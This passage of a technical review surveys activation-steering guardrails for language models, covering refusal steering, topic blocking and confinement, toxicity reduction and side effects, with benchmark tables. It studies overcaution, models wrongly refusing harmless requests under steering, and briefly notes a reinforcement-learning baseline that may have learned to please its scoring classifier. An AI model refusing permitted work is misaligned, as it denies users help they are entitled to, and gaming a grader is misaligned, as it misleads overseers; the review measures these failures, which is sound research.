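Combining the two vectors matters more than the exact curve. With the gate disabled, using only $v$ for the first sentence and only $a$ afterwards produced a refusal with an alternative for 11% of the MaliciousInstruct prompts, compared with 96% for the gradual schedule. Fixed strengths reached 83%, and strengths adjusted to the model's current alignment with refusal reached 97%.

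The full method, including its gate, had little effect on harmless requests. Llama answered 93.6% of XSTest prompts with or without it, and its GSM8K score fell from 74.6% to 74.3%. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share of XSTest prompts answered fell from 96.8% to 95.2%, and the GSM8K score barely changed. The builder has to fit the two vectors and choose a layer and two starting strengths. The researchers used 2,500 examples from BeaverTails to fit the vectors.

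On harmful requests, the method raised the share of Llama's replies that offered a safe alternative from 22.4% to 61.1%, but 18.0% of the replies with alternatives also contained harmful information, up from 8.6%. Replies with both therefore rose from about 2% to about 13% of the total, not counting harmful replies that offered no alternative. Qwen2.5 already offered alternatives to most harmful requests, and the method did not increase the share of safe ones. An operator whose model refuses too curtly might accept this trade-off for mild topics but would be unlikely to accept it for dangerous ones.

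### Where the threshold goes

In tests with prompts designed to get around safety training, AdaSteer, AlphaSteer and activation capping all substantially reduced harmful answers. It is harder to tell whether grading the strength causes fewer mistakes on harmless requests than using a gate.

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) provides the best independent evidence. For each of four models, it uses 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered. Another model wrote ten similar but harmless prompts for each one, five with the same structure and five with the same alarming words. Each cell gives the share of these harmless prompts that the steered model still answered and the change in its MMLU score, in points.

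| Method | Qwen2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 98.6% | 99.2% | 97.1% | 98.8% |
| Always on | 66.8%, −20.8 | 63.2%, −21.6 | 47.8%, −6.2 | 28.4%, −17.2 |
| CAST | 82.4%, −3.4 | 91.4%, −1.2 | 70.8%, −0.1 | 76.8%, −0.5 |
| AdaSteer | 84.4%, −2.5 | 96.0%, −11.9 | 65.3%, −5.8 | 86.7%, −4.0 |
| AlphaSteer | 94.2%, −4.9 | 95.8%, −10.3 | 73.8%, −2.5 | 94.8%, −10.2 |

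AlphaSteer preserved more harmless neighbors than CAST on all four models, and AdaSteer did so on three. A graded strength should help here, because a near miss gets a partial push instead of the full one. But AlphaSteer also lost more on MMLU than CAST did on all four models, and AdaSteer lost more on three, probably because a closed gate changes nothing, while a graded strength is rarely exactly zero. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) also found, on three models, that AlphaSteer preserved MMLU less well than the paper's own token-by-token gate for a given steering effect.

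On Llama 3.1 8B, the results depended heavily on the data. AlphaSteer made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless neighbors, mostly those that shared the structure of a harmful prompt. Sheng and colleagues had reported that the same model with AlphaSteer answered 91.2% of XSTest prompts, but XSTest mainly tests alarming words and could easily miss this fault. AdaSteer also made Llama refuse many harmless neighbors with alarming words, even though it was fitted on OR-Bench.

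Graded strength therefore makes the threshold problem less severe, but most of the problem now lies in the fitting data. The model still either answers or refuses, and every prompt has some strength at which it stops answering. AdaSteer's lines, AlphaSteer's list $w$ and the cap $\tau$ are all fitted to examples to determine how hard to push, and each can be badly wrong on a kind of prompt that the examples left out. A builder should include every kind of request the product receives in the harmless fitting data. To check how the method handles an unforeseen kind, the builder can leave one out, such as mathematics or a second language, refit the method and test on that kind.

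Setting very small strengths to zero would probably recover some of the lost MMLU accuracy, but the builder would again have to choose a threshold.

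## Blocking a topic or confining a model to one

A gate can respond to a request's topic as well as its harmfulness. An operator might want an assistant to refuse legal questions, or to refuse everything except health questions. With CAST, each rule needs only its own condition vector, $c$. Lee and colleagues made condition vectors for five topics: sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health consultation.

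### Building a condition for one topic

Lee and colleagues took 1,300 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and had GPT-4o rewrite each of them for every topic, keeping the first word, the sentence structure and the approximate length. "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three aspects of copyright law" and "Write three factors affecting digestive well-being". Together with the originals, this made six categories, each with 700 prompts for fitting and 500 for testing. (These add up to 1,200, which is the number of base instructions that Lee and colleagues give in the conference version of the paper.)

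The legal condition vector comes from contrasting the 700 legal prompts, each repeated five times to make the two sets equal in size, with the 3,500 prompts in the other five categories. A legal prompt and its counterparts in those categories have the same sentence structure, so the gate cannot separate them by structure alone. This improves on the data for CAST's harmfulness condition, which paired harmful requests with unrelated instructions.

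A separate search for each topic then set the layer, the threshold and the comparison. For two of the models, the gate switches steering on when the score is:

| Topic | Hermes 2 Pro 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | above 0.037 at layer 7 | above 0.034 at layer 5 |
| Legal opinions | below 0.021 at layer 4 | below 0.030 at layer 4 |
| Hate speech | above 0.029 at layer 7 | above 0.013 at layer 7 |
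| Crime planning | below 0.024 at layer 3 | below 0.030 at layer 3 |
| Health consultation | above 0.014 at layer 4 | above 0.012 at layer 3 |

Lee and colleagues chart the refusal rates for each category but give no figures in the text. They conclude that CAST can add refusal to a chosen category of prompts. The test was fairly easy, though, because they had told GPT-4o to make the topic of each prompt undeniable and to leave out the other topics. A real user might ask about the legal side of a medical problem, and these data probably contain no such mixed requests.

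The refusal count, which relies on matching a list of phrases, is also less reliable here than on general instructions. A good answer about copyright law or medicine could easily contain a listed word such as "illegal" or "consequences", so some proper answers probably counted as refusals, with or without steering.

### A legal rule on four requests

Lee, Padhi and colleagues, in *CAST*, a demonstration for IBM's toolkit, apply a rule against legal matters to eight requests on Hermes 2 Pro. They use a different gate from the one in the table above. It checks layer 7 and switches steering on when the score is below 0.038. Four of the requests show what the rule can and can't do:

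| Request | Score | Steering | Does it ask for legal advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short story about a dog | 0.0394 | Off | No |
| A courtroom-style analysis of employment contracts | 0.0334 | On | Arguably |
| How AI influences liability in medical malpractice cases | 0.0352 | On | No, it asks for general information |
| A design for a virtual legal assistant | 0.0296 | On | No, it asks for a product design |

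The steered model wrote the same opening to the dog story as the unsteered model. It answered the request about contracts by saying that it was not an attorney and could not give legal advice. Its reply about malpractice was much worse. The model digressed into whether AI can make decisions and then claimed that something was against its policy.

All three refusals are correct if the rule is "refuse legal matters", as the demonstration was meant to show, but at least two are mistakes if it is "refuse legal advice". Lowering the threshold to 0.034 would let the malpractice question through and still block the contract analysis. But no threshold on this score could block the contract analysis and allow the design request, because the design request has the lower score.

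The threshold can't be raised much either. At 0.040, steering would switch on for three of the demonstration's four non-legal requests, including the dog story.

The search for this gate reached an F1 of 0.829. If the search used equal numbers of legal and other prompts, as in the paper, a gate could get about that score by flagging 83% of the legal prompts and 17% of the others, or by missing 29% of the legal prompts with no false alarms. Either error rate would be high for a product, although false alarms may be rarer on ordinary requests than on prompts about neighboring topics such as crime.

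### Combining conditions

An operator can bar several topics by joining their conditions with "or". For hate speech and legal opinions on Hermes 2 Pro, the combined gate is

$$g = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_{\text{hate}} > 0.029 \ \text{ or } \ s_{\text{legal}} < 0.021 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where the software reads $s_{\text{hate}}$ at layer 7 and $s_{\text{legal}}$ at layer 4. The two checks can use different layers because both finish before layer 15, where steering begins on this model. Lee and colleagues also extended the refusals of Llama 3.1, which already refused crime planning and hate speech, to legal and health questions, while it went on answering ordinary prompts.

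Each added condition brings its own false alarms. Suppose five gates each wrongly flag 5% of ordinary requests. Joined with "or", they wrongly flag between 5% and 25%, depending on how much their errors overlap, and about 23% if the errors are independent. Testing each gate separately would not reveal this combined rate.

A rule can also subtract the refusal vector, so the model answers questions in a category it would otherwise refuse. Lee and colleagues combined rules that add refusal with rules that remove it, and found that the rules adding refusal generally became less effective. They suggest the conditions may conflict. For example, a question about the legal consequences of a burglary could meet both a legal condition that adds refusal and a crime condition that removes it.

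With their settings for Llama 3.1, the two kinds of rule could nearly cancel each other. The removing rule has the smaller strength at each layer but acts on almost twice as many layers. Added up over all the steered layers, the strengths come to 13.6 toward refusal and 15 away from it. If the vectors at these layers point in roughly the same direction, a request that triggers both rules gets almost no net push. The software could avoid this by never applying a removing rule to a request that an adding rule has flagged. Lee and colleagues do not report testing this.

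### Answering only one topic

To confine a model to one topic, the operator reverses the comparison that switches steering on. The health gate for Hermes 2 Pro normally switches steering on when the score is above 0.014. If it instead does so when the score is 0.014 or lower, the model should refuse everything that does not look like a health question.

An operator who confines a model to one topic doesn't have to list the barred topics. Lee and colleagues tested this with four categories they had left out of the fitting data: gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware. They report that confinement generalized well to all four, though how well depended on the permitted topic. By contrast, a rule that bars only listed topics lets through any topic that nobody thought to list.

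Reversing the comparison also changes the effect of the gate's errors. A health question that the gate misses gets an answer when the aim is to block health questions, but is wrongly refused when the aim is to confine the model to health, and those refusals affect the users the product is for. A threshold chosen for blocking is therefore unlikely to be right for confinement, where the gate first has to recognize nearly all permitted requests. A confined assistant will also receive greetings and follow-ups that name no topic, such as "Can you explain that more simply?", and none of the test categories covers these.

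An assistant with two permitted topics, such as health and law, should refuse a request only if it is not about health and not about law. If the rule used "or" instead of "and", it would refuse almost every request, since few are about both topics.

Confinement worked better for some topics than others. A model restricted to hate speech refused the other categories more effectively than one restricted to legal opinions. To explain this, Lee and colleagues used a separate language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the average cosine distance between the fitting prompts for the permitted topic and the test prompts for all the others. The greater the distance, the more the refusal rate rose on the other topics.

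This is plausible, because a distinctive topic is easier to separate from the rest. But the pattern comes from only five permitted topics, and the measure may exaggerate it. Lee and colleagues measured the increase in refusals, which is limited when a model already refuses many of the requests. When legal opinions are the permitted topic, the other topics include hate speech and crime planning, which Llama 3.1 tends to refuse anyway. When hate speech is the permitted topic, more of the other requests are ones a model would normally answer, so refusals can increase more.

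The finding is still discouraging for real products, since few operators want an assistant that discusses only hate speech. They are more likely to want a legal assistant, whose users will also ask about tax, insurance and employment, which are close to law in meaning.

Lee and colleagues tested steering as a way to confine a model to one topic, comparing it with a prompt that told the model to answer the permitted topic and refuse the rest. Steering did better for most of the topics, but the baseline was weak. They say they simply prompted the model, don't mention tuning the wording or adding examples, and plot the prompt's average result as a single line. The comparison also counts only the rise in refusals on other topics, so a model that refused everything would get the best possible score. These results give an operator little reason to skip a carefully written system prompt, which should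 be tested on permitted requests as well as barred ones.

### Refusing part of a topic

These rules treat all requests about a topic alike, but many content policies need to allow some and block others. When Lee and colleagues made their prompts, they asked GPT-4o for a version that "mentions something about" the topic, so their legal prompts include plain requests for information about the law. There is no reason to expect a condition vector made from such prompts to separate advice from information, which may be why the legal rule blocked the question about malpractice.

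*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to draw such a boundary in politics, so that a model refuses to write propaganda or targeted persuasion but still answers factual questions about the same election. The researchers all work at Multiverse Computing, so this is a company's account of its own method. They trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, for the model Qwen3-8B rather than steering its activations. (They use "steering" to refer to the instructions that generated refusals for the training data.) Their results are still relevant to activation steering because they show which examples a boundary of this kind requires.

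Training only on refusals of manipulative political requests made the model more likely to refuse in general, much as an always-on refusal vector would. In one version, the share of these requests that the model refused rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, but its refusals of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are not specifically about politics, also rose from 2% to 74%.

The researchers then made pairs of requests on the same political subject, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. In a separate training run, they added 4,986 of the harmless requests to the training data. For these, the training kept the model's output probabilities close to those of the original model. They tested the result on 1,539 held-out pairs:

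| Training data | Manipulative requests refused | Harmless counterparts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Without the harmless counterparts | 91.88% | 32.94% |
| With the harmless counterparts | 87.72% | 4.16% |

For every 100 requests of each kind, the model made about 29 fewer wrong refusals and about 4 fewer correct ones. The measure $d'$, which compares the two refusal rates, rose from about 1.8 to 2.9, so the model became better at distinguishing the two kinds of request rather than just refusing less often.

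The evidence covers only one topic and mainly one model, and the training and test pairs came from the same generator. The test pairs started from an earlier set of prompts, but López-Ávila and colleagues had not finished checking the two sets for near-duplicates. Requests from real users could be harder to classify. The researchers also point out that whoever deploys the model chooses where to draw the line between harmful persuasion and legitimate political information, so an operator has to settle that policy before making the pairs.

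An operator could use similar pairs to fit a gate that controls when steering applies. For a ban on legal advice, one pair might be the barred question "Should I sue my landlord over this leak?" and the permitted question "What does the law say about landlords and repairs?" A trained probe would probably work better here than a CAST-style condition vector, which might separate housing law from tax law instead of advice from information.

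The categories of a general safety classifier may not match the topic to be blocked either. López-Ávila and colleagues note that the elections category of Llama Guard 3 covers only false information about electoral systems and processes, so it leaves out political persuasion.

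## Reducing toxic text

A guardrail against toxic language should let the model answer, whereas a topic rule makes it refuse. A user who asks for a reply to an angry customer still needs the reply, without insults. The steering vector therefore has to change the model's wording without changing the content. The opening words usually determine whether a reply is a refusal, but an insult can appear anywhere in a text, so the software has to be ready to steer at every token. Each time it steers, it can damage the text.

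### How researchers measure toxicity

Most of the studies below use the same toxicity test. The model continues sentence openings from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, often 1,000 of them, and a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa labels each continuation as toxic or not. The researchers also measure the model's perplexity on Wikipedia sentences and its MMLU score to check whether steering has harmed its general performance. Some studies also use TET, a harder set of 2,546 prompts designed to draw out toxic replies.

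Without steering, recent open models write toxic continuations for only about 3% to 6% of the RealToxicityPrompts sample. A method that cuts the rate from 0.7% to 0.1% changes about six continuations in 1,000.

The measured toxicity rate also depends on which model does the scoring. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) scored continuations from unsteered Gemma2-2B. A RoBERTa classifier rated 4.17% of them as toxic, Llama 3 8B Instruct rated 13.42%, and a model with 72 billion parameters rated 14.17%. The ranking of steering methods can also change with the scorer. By RoBERTa's scores, inference-time intervention (ITI), which pushes activations across the boundary of a linear classifier, beat contrastive activation addition by 0.74% to 1.20%. The other two models scored the methods about equal or put ITI slightly behind.

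Steering can reduce toxicity by making the model produce gibberish, which is rarely toxic. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) applied contrastive activation addition at every layer of DeepSeek-7B. The share of toxic continuations fell from 4.30% to 0.07%, but perplexity rose from 8.49 to over 1,000 and the MMLU score fell to 23%, which is no better than guessing.

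Wikipedia perplexity is only an indirect check on the quality of the steered model's output, because it measures how well the model predicts text that people wrote. Some studies instead use another model, Mistral 7B, to compute the perplexity of the steered model's output. This is closer to testing what a user sees, but repetitive text can score well because it is easy to predict. Perplexity scores from the two methods are not comparable.

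### From a fixed vector to trained maps

The results of activation addition, a 2023 method that takes its vector from one pair of prompts, depend heavily on the settings. In Nguyen and colleagues' test on Gemma2-2B, it reduced toxicity only from 4.17% to 3.96% and left MMLU at 53%. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, tuned every method for low toxicity. In their test, activation addition reduced toxicity on the same model from 4.16% to 1.10%, but MMLU fell from 54.5% to 35.8%.

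In 2024, Singh and colleagues tested their two affine methods on GPT-2 large. They sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts, scored them with Perspective API, an online toxicity scorer, and averaged the highest score from each prompt. Adding the difference between the mean activations for toxic and non-toxic text lowered this average from 0.39 to 0.33, and matching the covariance as well lowered it to 0.29. Perplexity rose from 24.7 to 28.0 and 30.7, respectively. DExperts, an older method that relies on fine-tuned models, did better on toxicity, at 0.21, and at least as well on fluency, with a perplexity of 27.2.

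Linear-AcT (linear activation transport) gives each number in the activation its own scale and shift:

$$h'_j = \omega_j h_j + b_j$$

Suppose that one of these numbers takes the values 1, 3 and 5 on toxic sentences and 2, 3 and 4 on non-toxic ones. Both averages are 3, so steering by the difference of means would not change it. Multiplying by $\omega = 0.5$ and adding $b = 1.5$ turns the toxic values into 2, 3 and 4, the same as the non-toxic ones.

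To fit the map, the builder sorts the steered toxic values $x$ and the non-toxic values $y$, pairs them in order, and minimizes the average squared gap:

$$W_2^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(x_{(i)} - y_{(i)}\big)^2$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest value. Linear-AcT solves this one layer at a time with a formula that doesn't account for how each change affects later layers. Rodríguez and colleagues' method, LinEAS, uses the same kind of map but trains the maps for all layers together, so training adjusts each map based on the gaps it leaves at later layers.

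They fitted both methods on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. Each cell gives Gemma2-2B first and Qwen-7B second.

| Method | Toxic, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxic, TET | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.0%, 3.9% | 13.4%, 25.2% | 14.8, 10.7 | 53.0%, 74.3% |
| Prompt | 4.6%, 6.8% | 12.3%, 21.2% | 14.8, 10.7 | 53.2%, 74.2% |
| Contrastive addition, all layers | 0.8%, 1.2% | 2.4%, 9.3% | 23.5, 12.8 | 26.9%, 48.6% |
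| Linear-AcT | 1.6%, 2.3% | 7.8%, 16.0% | 14.8, 10.8 | 52.4%, 73.6% |
| LinEAS | 0.7%, 1.9% | 4.0%, 15.4% | 15.5, 10.8 | 52.2%, 73.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.8%, 1.3% | 3.5%, 6.6% | 15.4, 10.7 | 52.6%, 74.1% |

LinEAS clearly beat Linear-AcT only on Gemma, where it also used twice as many parameters. On Qwen-7B the TET difference was within the spread between runs, and on DeepSeek-7B Linear-AcT did slightly better. Training all the layers together may help, but these results don't isolate its effect.

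The prompt was an instruction to continue the text "in a non-toxic way". It raised toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts for three of the four models but lowered it on TET for all four, by one to four points. Rodríguez and colleagues describe only this wording, so the result is weak evidence of what a careful prompt could do.

The reinforcement-learning baseline trained a small set of extra weights by rewarding the model for text that the RoBERTa classifier scored as non-toxic. On TET, it produced fewer toxic continuations than LinEAS on all four models, and fewer than half as many on Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-7B. However, the final test was scored with the same classifier, so the model may partly have learned to score well on that classifier. Training took 5,940 seconds, compared with 564 for LinEAS and 16 for Linear-AcT.

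LinEAS can also select which numbers to change. A penalty during training pushes each $\omega_j$ toward 1 and each $b_j$ toward 0, the values that leave a number unchanged. On Qwen-7B, Rodríguez and colleagues kept the reduction in toxicity while steering only about 1% of the numbers, and perplexity and MMLU improved slightly.

### Correcting the error from layer to layer

After steering at one layer, some of the gap between toxic and non-toxic activations remains, and the next layer can widen it again. Nguyen and colleagues treat this as a problem for a PID controller, a standard device in engineering that corrects a machine according to its present error, its accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. Here the error $r_k$ is the difference between the average non-toxic and toxic activations at layer $k$, and the controller runs across layers instead of time:

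$$h'_k = h_k + \alpha u_k, \qquad u_k = K_p r_k + K_i s_k + K_d d_k$$

In this formula, $s_k$ is the sum of the errors at all earlier layers, and $d_k$ is the change in the error since the previous layer. Ordinary steering has only the first term, so its correction shrinks with the error, and a small error can persist. The sum term adds to the correction when errors have accumulated over earlier layers, while the last term weakens the correction when the error is shrinking fast, to avoid overshooting. For example, suppose the error in one component is 2, 1.5 and 1.2 at three successive layers. With $K_p = 1$, $K_i = 0.1$ and $K_d = 0.05$, the correction at the third layer is $1.2 + 0.35 - 0.015 = 1.535$ instead of 1.2.

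PID steering cut toxicity from 4.17% to 0.51% on Gemma2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% on Llama3-8B. Wikipedia perplexity rose from 13.98 to 15.22 on Gemma and from 9.06 to 9.56 on Llama, and MMLU fell by 1.8 and 0.8 points respectively. Much of the improvement over plain addition came from recomputing each gap after steering the earlier layers, which is simpler than the controller. As measured by the 72-billion-parameter judge, 5.80% of Gemma's output was toxic when steering used only the first term, 3.70% with recomputed gaps, and 3.40% with the two extra terms as well. The corresponding figures for Llama were 7.30%, 5.73% and 4.90%.

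The controller works only while the builder is making the vectors. As Skifstad and colleagues point out, PID steering computes its corrections in advance, so a deployed model gets the same vectors whatever it is writing. Their own method measures the activation at each token. With $v_k$ as the unit vector from the toxic mean toward the non-toxic one, the update is

$$u_k = (\beta_k^* - v_k \cdot h_k)\,K_k v_k, \qquad \beta_k^* = \lambda \mu_k$$

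The bracket is the distance between the activation's component along $v_k$ and a target level $\beta_k^*$. The target is the distance $\mu_k$ between the two means times a strength $\lambda$ that the operator sets. If the matrix $K_k$ left vectors unchanged, this would be the affine steering described earlier, which sets the component to a fixed level. Suppose $v_k = (1,0)$, the component is −1 and the target is 2. Affine steering adds $(3,0)$. If $K_k v_k = (0.6, 0.3)$, the new method adds $(1.8, 0.9)$ and relies on later layers to carry the change further.

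To find $K_k$, Skifstad and colleagues use the linear quadratic regulator, a classic method of optimal control. It minimizes a total cost over all the layers,

$$\sum_k \left(\delta_k^{\top} Q_k\,\delta_k + u_k^{\top} R_k\,u_k\right)$$

where $\delta_k$ is the deviation from the target. $Q_k$ sets the penalty for missing the target and $R_k$ the penalty for large interventions. The calculation starts at the last layer and works backward, so each correction allows for its effect on the layers after it. It needs a linear approximation of every layer, which the researchers compute once and reuse for all inputs. This is reasonable if a layer responds to small changes in much the same way on different inputs. On Gemma-2-2B, their measure of this similarity, which runs from 0 to 1, reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but was lower in the middle, where steering often works best.

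$K_k v_k$ does not depend on the token, so a developer could compute it in advance and store one vector per layer, which would reduce the computation needed when the model runs.

Each cell below gives the toxicity rate on RealToxicityPrompts, the perplexity of the output under Mistral 7B, and the MMLU score. "PID with live measurements" is a baseline that Skifstad and colleagues built by giving a PID controller the same measurements that their own method uses.

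| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.16%, 8.95, 54.5% | 5.14%, 6.74, 66.0% | 3.26%, 8.30, 79.4% |
| Linear-AcT | 0.92%, 8.77, 54.4% | 1.04%, 7.46, 67.0% | 0.78%, 8.94, 79.0% |
| PID steering | 0.86%, 8.20, 54.0% | 0.70%, 7.59, 66.8% | 3.52%, 8.99, 78.5% |
| PID with live measurements | 0.80%, 11.68, 53.2% | 0.66%, 8.10, 65.8% | 0.60%, 8.17, 78.6% |
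| Optimal control | 0.18%, 12.26, 53.6% | 0.12%, 8.35, 67.1% | 0.12%, 9.01, 78.5% |

Optimal control had the lowest toxicity on all three models and changed MMLU little, but its effect on fluency varied widely. On Gemma, it raised perplexity by 37%. A version of AcT that only shifts the mean reached 0.50% toxicity on the same model with a perplexity of 8.70, so optimal control removed about three more toxic continuations per 1,000, with a considerable loss of fluency. On Qwen-2.5-14B, the loss was small. On Qwen-2.5-32B, live PID and optimal control had nearly the same toxicity (0.28% and 0.22%), which suggests that on larger models, measuring the activation may matter more than optimizing the response.

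PID steering did not work at all on Qwen-2.5-14B in this test. Nguyen and colleagues had not reported toxicity results for that model, and the failure may be due to the settings Skifstad and colleagues chose. Still, a builder can't assume that a method that works on Gemma and Llama will work on another model family.

### Steering only the toxic tokens

Most of these methods steer without first checking whether the text is toxic. Optimal control adjusts how strongly it steers, but it moves harmless activations toward the same target as toxic ones.

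In their GPT-2 experiments, Singh and colleagues steered the activation at each step only if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic mean. For controlling generation, this worked better than using a trained classifier to decide when to steer.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS), first released in December 2025, replaces that yes-or-no rule with a probability at each token and layer:

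$$h' = \big(1 - g(h)\big)\,h + g(h)\,T(h), \qquad g(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

$T$ can be any steering method, such as adding $\alpha v$. The gate $g$ is a linear probe trained to tell 32 toxic sentences from 32 ordinary ones. With so few examples and thousands of numbers in each activation, a probe could separate the two sets by chance, so the researchers first reduce each activation to five principal components. They train the probe on activations averaged over each sentence, because nobody has labeled which tokens make a sentence toxic, but apply it to single tokens.

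One demonstration steered a model away from bananas, a harmless stand-in for toxic content. Asked to continue a fairy tale about an old man in a forest, the model under always-on contrastive addition began writing about programming. With DSAS, it continued the tale, even at twice the steering strength. DSAS helped less when the prompt did trigger steering. Given a prompt about a monkey eating bananas, the model under contrastive addition with DSAS produced nonsense about numbered files. This kept bananas out of the text, but a toxicity guardrail that produced similar nonsense when given an angry customer's letter would be useless.

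The main test used TET and varied the strength of each method. To compare the cost of steering, one can pick settings that leave about the same amount of toxic text. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, three methods come close to 11.5%:

| Method | Toxic, TET | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.50% | 13.65 | 60.83% |
| CAST | 11.46% | 14.28 | 59.09% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.42% | 14.19 | 60.03% |
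| ITI with DSAS | 11.79% | 14.10 | 59.96% |

At this level, DSAS has no real advantage over AlphaSteer and a small one over CAST. Its benefit is clearer when the operator wants less toxicity. With perplexity allowed to rise by at most 5% and MMLU to fall by at most 3%, the lowest toxicity was 9.78% for LinEAS alone and 3.98% for LinEAS with DSAS. The gate spares some ordinary text, so the operator can steer toxic text more strongly with the same overall damage.

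DSAS did not always outperform CAST. On Qwen 2.5 7B, toxicity was 11.13% for CAST, 12.80% for LinEAS with DSAS, and 9.79% for contrastive addition with DSAS. Training the gate and the LinEAS maps together, with a penalty for changing ordinary text, cut toxicity on Gemma 2 2B from 2.26% to as little as 0.91% but did not help on Qwen 2.5 7B.

The gate also detects toxic text regardless of why the model is processing it. If a user pastes in an abusive message and asks for a summary, the quoted insults could trigger steering even though the task is harmless. A test that only has the model continue sentences would not reveal this problem, so builders should also test requests like this one.

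### Steering only some of the numbers

Even when a token needs steering, many of the numbers in its activation may not. In GAPS, Fereidouni and colleagues keep a gate such as CAST's or DSAS's and add two masks, which hold a 0 or a 1 for each number in the activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,g(h)\,\big(m^{\text{sep}} \odot m^{\text{post}}(h)\big) \odot v$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The builder sets $m^{\text{sep}}$ in advance to keep only the numbers that reliably differ between toxic and non-toxic examples. The software recomputes $m^{\text{post}}$ at each token to keep the numbers whose current values look more toxic than non-toxic. It assumes that each number follows a normal curve in both kinds of text and compares the heights of the two curves at the current value.

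For example, suppose one number averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in non-toxic text, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The curves cross at 1, so GAPS steers a value of 1.5 but not a value of 0.5. With $\alpha = 1$ and the token gate fully open, the vector subtracts 2, so 1.5 becomes −0.5. The sharp cutoff has the odd result that a value just above 1 ends up near −1, while a value just below 1 does not move.

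Fereidouni and colleagues tested GAPS at layer 15 of Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B on RealToxicityPrompts. They used the same limits on lost capability as the DSAS study, except that they measured MMLU performance as the average probability the model assigns to the correct option.

| Toxic continuations | Gemma-3 with CAST | Gemma-3 with DSAS | Qwen-3 with CAST | Qwen-3 with DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
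| No steering | 6.52% | 6.52% | 6.42% | 6.42% |
| Token gate only | 3.70% | 3.52% | 3.56% | 4.06% |
| With $m^{\text{sep}}$ | 2.78% | 2.06% | 3.20% | 3.18% |
| With $m^{\text{post}}$ | 3.06% | 1.26% | 2.16% | 1.86% |
| With both masks | 2.14% | 0.48% | 2.12% | 2.32% |

The mask that changes with each token usually helped more than the fixed one. Using both masks was best in three of the four cases, but on Qwen-3 with DSAS the fixed mask made the result worse.

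Two settings on Gemma-3 can be compared at about the same toxicity, since both leave about 2.1% of continuations toxic. CAST with both masks has a Wikipedia perplexity of 15.70 and an MMLU probability of 0.569, while DSAS with only the fixed mask has 16.34 and 0.571. The unsteered perplexity is 16.06. The setting that includes $m^{\text{post}}$ is therefore slightly more fluent, although the two also use different token gates. Fereidouni and colleagues report that, across the full range of strengths, adding both masks gave equal or lower perplexity at any given toxicity on both models. On MMLU, the masks helped Gemma-3 but made little difference to Qwen-3.

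GAPS also assumes that toxic and non-toxic text are equally common, which is far from true in most products. If only 1% of tokens were toxic, the cutoff in the example would move from 1 to about 3.3, and the mask would miss about 90% of the toxic values. A single value is too weak a signal to identify toxic tokens reliably when they are this rare. The equal weighting makes more sense when the token gate has already picked out text likely to be toxic, so a builder should test the masks together with that gate.

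## Side effects on fluency, capability and other behavior

Most toxicity studies check for damage with perplexity and MMLU. Both scores can stay level while steering changes the model in ways users would notice, such as making it more likely to flatter them or shifting its political opinions. Researchers use "entanglement" for changes in behaviors other than the one being steered. They measure it by running the steered and unsteered models on the same prompts and scoring both on many behaviors.

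### Lost coherence and accuracy

Work on side effects grew out of demonstrations that looked promising. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a sparse-autoencoder feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made the model talk about the bridge. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) tested whether steering such features could reduce social bias. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi et al., 2026) summarizes the outcome as unpredictable effects on other behaviors and less coherent text at extreme steering strengths.

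Sprejer and colleagues measured how much feature steering reduces accuracy. They used Goodfire's Auto Steer tool, which takes a written description of a behavior, generates examples with and without it, finds the SAE features that distinguish them and computes a value for each feature. The researchers tried 14 descriptions, such as being funny or being concise, on 171 MMLU questions, and told the models to reason before answering. GPT-4o-mini rated the responses out of 5 for coherence and for the requested behavior. Each table cell gives the result for Llama 3.1 8B first and Llama 3.3 70B second.

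| Measure | No steering | Prompt | Auto Steer | Prompt and Auto Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested behavior | 2.78, 3.09 | 2.98, 3.11 | 3.34, 3.57 | 3.86, 3.33 |
| Coherence | 4.6, 4.9 | 4.6, 4.9 | 2.2, 3.9 | 2.5, 4.4 |
| MMLU accuracy | 64.1%, 85.5% | 66.2%, 86.9% | 46.3%, 73.4% | 52.9%, 79.0% |

Auto Steer lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 18 points and the larger model's by 12. The prompt didn't lower accuracy, but it raised the behavior score by only 0.20 and 0.02 points. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a prompt would lower accuracy if it changed behavior as much as Auto Steer did.

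The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the behavior being steered. On the 8B model, accuracy was 60.8% when Auto Steer made the answers concise, 32.2% when it made them humorous and 24.7%, no better than guessing, when it made them educational and accessible. Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it had no properly marked answer, so some of the loss comes from missing or improperly marked answers.

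Incoherent responses were more often wrong, but the correlation between coherence and accuracy was only about 0.30. Coherence therefore accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in accuracy, so neither measure can substitute for the other.
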